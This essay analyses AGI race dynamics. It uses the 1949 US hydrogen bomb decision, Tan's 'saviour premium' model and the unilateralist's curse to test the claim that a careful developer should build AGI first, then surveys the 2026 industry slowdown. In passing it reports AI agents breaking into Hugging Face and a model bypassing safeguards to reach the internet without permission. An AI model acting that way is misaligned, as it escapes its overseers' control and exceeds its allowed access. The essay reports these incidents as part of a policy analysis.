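In 1949 the American government had to decide whether to start a crash programme for a weapon that its rival might be building. On 3 September, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and scientists worked out from it that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb at the end of August. In an estimate dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

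American officials knew even less about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. They had no firm evidence of a programme, but inferred from the Soviet atomic test that Soviet physicists could probably build a hydrogen bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice on the hydrogen bomb. In their report of 30 October 1949, the members estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They unanimously advised against it. In an annex, six of the eight members present argued that the United States should never build the weapon. They considered the objection that the Soviet Union might succeed in building one, and replied that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one and that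 the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspections. None of the eight claimed to know how far the Soviet Union had got. They thought the United States did not need to know, because it would detect a test and could survive the Soviet Union getting the weapon first.

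Their opponents thought it could not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in November that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States didn't. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to President Truman that the country should not give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for a few minutes. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official at the meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. The advisers said they could, and Truman replied that in that case the United States had no choice. He announced the decision the same day.

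Truman asked what the Soviet Union was able to do, and did not wait to learn what it had done. This is close to minimax regret, a rule that can justify acting on a merely possible loss if the loss is large enough. Everyone involved had a fairly clear idea of the hydrogen bomb's power, so his reasoning didn't rely on ignorance of what it would do. They disagreed about how bad it would be to get it second.

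American fear of the Soviet Union soon grew. Two days after the decision, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb and given secrets to the Soviet Union. Later in February, an American general, Herbert Loper, considered the most the Soviet Union might have achieved and concluded that it could already be producing hydrogen bombs. In March, Truman made the American programme a matter of the highest urgency.

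The officials were right that there was a Soviet programme. A group of physicists in Moscow had been working on the problem since 1948. But the programme was far from production, and neither country yet had a design that would work at full scale. American calculations in 1950 cast serious doubt on the design Truman's advisers had in mind, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find a better one until 1951. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, the race was probably not very decisive at first, because spending more and hurrying could achieve little until somebody had the right idea.

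The United States tested a nuclear device of about 10 megatons in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a much smaller one of a different type in August 1953. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention these tests as possible examples of a state revealing its strength to deter a rival. If the American test was meant as a deterrent, it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a weapon of comparable design in 1955.

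Nobody knows whether American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken it as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the American programme, argued that the United States could safely have waited for a Soviet test anyway, because it could have built its own weapon soon afterwards and its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. York's argument works even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, but it depends on a test that others can detect and on enough time to respond. A developer could finish an AGI inside a data centre without a rival noticing.

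## The claim that a careful developer should be first

A developer that can't see how far its rivals have got usually can't see how careful they are either, but it may still be sure that it is more careful. In the steward version of the argument, this confidence is a reason to go first, because nobody knows what AGI will bring and the developer that would handle a surprise best should have AGI before the others.

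### Why developers say they build it

The fullest case of this kind is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company thought making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and it wanted to find out which. It argued that much of the necessary research needs the largest models, because they differ in kind from small ones, because some dangers may appear only near human level, and because some safety methods don't work on weaker systems. If safety proved impossible, Anthropic would try to collect the evidence and warn others.

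This argument makes better use of unpredictability than most. If everyone knew how hard safety was, there would be less need for a careful developer to find out. But Anthropic also pointed out that the cases where safety is hardest might look like the easiest ones until somebody has built a very powerful system, so the warning could come too late.

The argument also supports being near the front without being first. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By November 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index.

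Premise 2, that someone will build AGI whatever we do, gives a reason to join in even to someone who doubts that AGI should be built. The Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted a passage, apparently from an Anthropic document, in which the company calls its work a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than developers who care less about safety.

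OpenAI has made a similar argument. In 2023, it hoped to "steward AGI into existence" by releasing increasingly powerful systems and learning from each. In May of that year, three of its leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, so people had to get superintelligence right (Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*). According to Tan, Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, whose systems he considered misaligned, and promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

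Tan thinks Musk, Altman and Amodei all justify moving fast by their belief that they are better at safety. This explanation fits Amodei best. Musk's complaint was partly about what his rivals' systems would value, and according to Tan, Altman argued that democracies should get AGI before authoritarian states do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects part of this description. By "Race to the Top" he means showing that careful practices are possible and making other companies want to copy them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and nobody has independently measured the effect.

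Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also gives a reason for going first that is unrelated to copying: authoritarian states must not build AI first. In January 2026 he had similarly written that disaster was plausible because AI is unpredictable, but that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies (Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*). The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read that essay as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

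### What a difference in safety is worth

Tan's model can put a price on the belief that one is safer than one's rival. Its main version assumes that both countries are equally likely to deploy a safe system. Now let q₁ be the chance that our own system is safe, as we judge it, and q₂ the chance that the rival's is. If the loser gets nothing, leading is better for us than following by

q₁V − I + D(q₁ − q₂),

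where V is the prize, I the cost of deploying and D the cost of a disaster to each side. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the harm we expect to prevent by keeping a less careful rival from going first. We deploy once V is above

(I − D(q₁ − q₂))/q₁.

Suppose that a disaster costs 10 and deploying costs 1, and that we think our system is 50 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's 40 per cent. The premium is 10 × 0.1, or 1, which covers the cost of deploying, so any prize is enough. If we thought both systems were 50 per cent likely to be safe, we would need a prize of 2 to deploy. With the original probabilities and a disaster that costs 100, the premium is 10, and we would deploy even if a safe AGI had a somewhat negative value to us.

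In the main model, a greater fear of disaster doesn't change when countries deploy. In this version, the more a country fears disaster, the sooner it deploys, provided it trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals.

The premium also depends only on the difference between the two developers' chances of building a safe system. A developer with a 15 per cent chance, facing a rival with a 5 per cent chance, gets the same premium as one with 95 per cent facing 85. So a developer can be right that it is the safest and still be very dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

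The premium is reasonable if the rival is certain to deploy. In the example, going first lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 per cent. But Tan assumes that certainty, which is a strong form of premise 2. Suppose instead that if we wait, the rival might never deploy, in which case nobody gains or loses anything.

| If we wait, the rival's chance of deploying | We deploy above, if a disaster costs 10 | We deploy above, if a disaster costs 100 |
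|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | any prize |
| 90% | 1.2 | any prize |
| 80% | 2.4 | 6 |
| 50% | 6 | 42 |
| 0 | 12 | 102 |

If our system is 50 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's is 40 per cent likely, going first makes a disaster less likely only if the rival's chance of deploying is above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger the reason to hurry above that threshold and to wait below it. The more careful we are than the rival, the less certain we need to be that it will deploy. If our system were 80 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's still 40 per cent, going first would reduce the danger whenever the rival was more than 33 per cent likely to deploy.

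Racing can also cancel the careful developer's safety advantage. Suppose our system would have a 60 per cent chance of being safe if we built it at our own pace and 50 per cent if we raced, while the rival's would have a 50 per cent chance at its own pace and 40 per cent in a race. We are ten points safer under either condition. But if we race and win, the world gets a system that is 50 per cent likely to be safe, the same as if we hold back and the rival takes its time. An advocate of racing has to compare how safe our system would be if we hurried with how safe the rival's would be if we weren't chasing it, and people who call themselves the careful side seldom make that comparison.

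### When each rival thinks it is the safer one

Suppose two developers each have a 45 per cent chance of building a safe system, but each estimates its own chance at 50 per cent and the other's at 40. Each sees a premium of 1 and will deploy for any prize. If they had judged correctly, both would have waited for a prize of about 2.2. The chance of disaster is 55 per cent whoever goes first, so hurrying doesn't make disaster less likely, and both lose time they could have spent on safety.

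If five developers all claim to be the safest, at least four are wrong, and an outsider who knows nothing else about them has no reason to believe one claim over the others. A developer's sincerity is only weak evidence, because its staff would probably believe they were the most careful whether or not they were. They chose to work for that company, they see its precautions every day, and they hear about other companies' precautions mainly when something goes wrong.

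Two rival developers can both be right in claiming to have the better values, because each judges by its own standards. They can't both be right in claiming to be more careful, because a system that escapes control harms them both, and at most one of them can have the better record on the risk of escape.

The steward's reasoning can also increase the number of racers. If Musk founded xAI because he didn't trust OpenAI and Google to develop AI safely, his distrust added another developer to the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms moves effort from safety to speed, so a newcomer would have to be careful enough to offset that shift.

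### The unilateralist's curse

Tan describes his formula as a version of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg set out in 2016. The curse arises when several people who want the same thing can each take a step on their own, and each has to judge whether it would do good. Since only one of them has to act, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even if its members judge well on average.

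Suppose ten developers could each release a system that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that at least one developer releases its system is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The usual advice to someone in this position is to be slower to act alone than their own judgement suggests, for example by following what most of the group thinks or asking why nobody else has acted yet.

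Tan's model differs somewhat from this. In it, a country may know that deployment is a bad bet for everyone, but deploy because it expects its rival to do so otherwise. In Bostrom and colleagues' case, people who pooled their judgements would usually hold back. Tan's two countries could agree on every number except their own safety and still race. Their goals also conflict, since each wants the prize for itself. His formula combines pre-emption with a country's belief in its own care, and correcting for the curse would remove only the mistaken part of that belief.

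The curse applies better to the question of which developer goes first. Developers will make errors in estimating their own safety, and the one that overestimates its safety most will see the largest premium on going first and move soonest. The first to deploy is therefore likely to be less safe than it thinks, even if developers judge their own safety accurately on average.

The curse seems to support premise 2, as an advocate of racing might say, because with enough developers one of them will go ahead. But it doesn't follow that a careful developer should join them. If an eleventh developer enters, half as likely as the others to make the mistake, the chance that somebody releases the system rises from 65 to about 67 per cent. The newcomer helps only if it prevents a release by somebody else or makes the other ten less likely to make the mistake.

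The advice to ask why nobody else has acted is also harder to follow in a race for AGI. If no other developer has deployed AGI, the others may have looked at the evidence and held back, or they may not be able to build it yet.

### Whether anyone can check who is more careful

The best reply to all this is that some developers are more careful than others, and people can find out which. The more careful ones test more, spend more on security, report incidents, and sometimes give up revenue. Similarly, a patient can check a surgeon's claim to be safer than average by looking at the surgeon's results, even if every surgeon makes the same claim.

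AGI has no results to examine yet, but outsiders could check developers' practices. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank regulators similarly sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic promised to provide this access without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

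Before that, people who wanted to judge a company's care had to rely mostly on what it chose to publish. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*), and a company in that position doesn't know whether it is more careful than the others.

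Evaluators inside one company can't show whether it is more careful than its rivals. For example, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Without similar figures from its rivals, nobody can tell whether it now has fewer weaknesses than they do or merely started with more. Evaluators at every company would let people compare precautions, but nobody can yet measure how much a given precaution lowers the chance of disaster from AGI.

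Even if one developer were shown to be more careful, it would not follow that it should hurry. In the example, the rival's system was 40 per cent likely to be safe and ours 50 per cent. If the rival adopted our methods and reached 50 per cent, the chance of disaster if it went first would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, the same as if we went first. The premium would disappear without either side having to race. This is roughly what Amodei hopes the Race to the Top will do. A developer might reasonably object that its rival won't copy its methods, or can't be trusted to, and that may well be true of a hostile government.

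### Calls to slow down in 2026

People have said for decades that someone would build AGI anyway, and for most of that time no leading developer tried holding back to see what the others would do. In 2026, some did hold back a little.

In the January exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. In July, people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including co-founders and chief scientists, signed a letter in favour of slowing down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the letter and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

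OpenAI slowed down alone that summer, though not by choice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It later wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole industry seemed to be holding back. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, except that the companies had no formal agreement.

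By September the companies were asking outsiders to restrain them, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In his essay of September 12, Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. Besides the evaluators, he proposed that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

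Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compared it to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks there is a great deal to learn, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the same reasoning as in the theory of waiting.

Altman agreed with him within days. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but accepted that it has costs. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*), and added that companies could start without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition rules. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet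 without permission.

The American government didn't join in. Trump still wanted to stay ahead of China, and the White House Accord put no limit on speed. The government did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline may help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't require either to slow down. Amodei's proposal is limited too, because he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

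The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentioned a Washington Post report from early November that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing stronger models despite their calls for restraint.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. OpenAI's essay ended with the claim that the company would rather never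 build superintelligence than give up human control to get it.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this almost laughably small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from superintelligence, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first step. He wants a law to require a longer one, initially about 60 to 90 days, according to a fuller Chinese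 version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

### Whether someone would build it anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on their own for weeks at a time, and both stayed in business, so the July letter was too pessimistic if it meant that no company could do this. Anthropic's shares rose by 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay. The company had raised 81.3 billion dollars on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and one day's share price is poor evidence of what a delay costs, but investors evidently didn't treat a short one as ruinous.

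Circumstances made it easier for both companies to stop. OpenAI had just lost control of some of its agents, so carrying on as before would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in the world and delayed its next one by at least six weeks, roughly as long as a model usually keeps first place. No company that was behind and had had no accident is yet known to have chosen to fall further behind. There may also be a commercial motive. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slower progress suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last.

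Testing premise 2 requires knowing how rivals respond when one developer stops, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence about that. The companies seemed to slow down together in August, but they had all just heard about the Hugging Face incident, and the White House was planning to vet their most advanced models, so they may have been reacting to the same news instead of to one another. Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's proposal, which suggests that one company's public position can influence another's. But OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own, and its essay of 30 November offered principles without a matching delay. The behavior of two American companies is also weak evidence of how a Chinese developer would respond.

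None of these pauses was an attempt to avoid AGI. Amodei still considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, and OpenAI still thinks it imperative to build smarter AI. So the year's events leave open whether someone would eventually build AGI. But the case for racing usually needs the stronger claim that others will build it as fast as they can, regardless of what anyone else does or what goes wrong, and the events count against that claim. A developer that believes only that someone will build AGI eventually has a reason to prepare for it, but not much reason to hurry.

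Tan predicts that voluntary pauses won't work, because they leave the prize and the danger unchanged. Amodei is only a little more hopeful, and thinks that only a law can make sure everybody complies. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also risk breaking competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. No company can stop its competitors from carrying on, but the American government could slow down every company in the United States. If it declines to because someone will build AGI anyway, its decision helps make that true. It doesn't control China, so it can still argue that China will carry on, but it has hardly begun to find out what China would agree to.

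Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January. If a rival has released a better model by then, that decision will be a harder test than any the companies faced in 2026.
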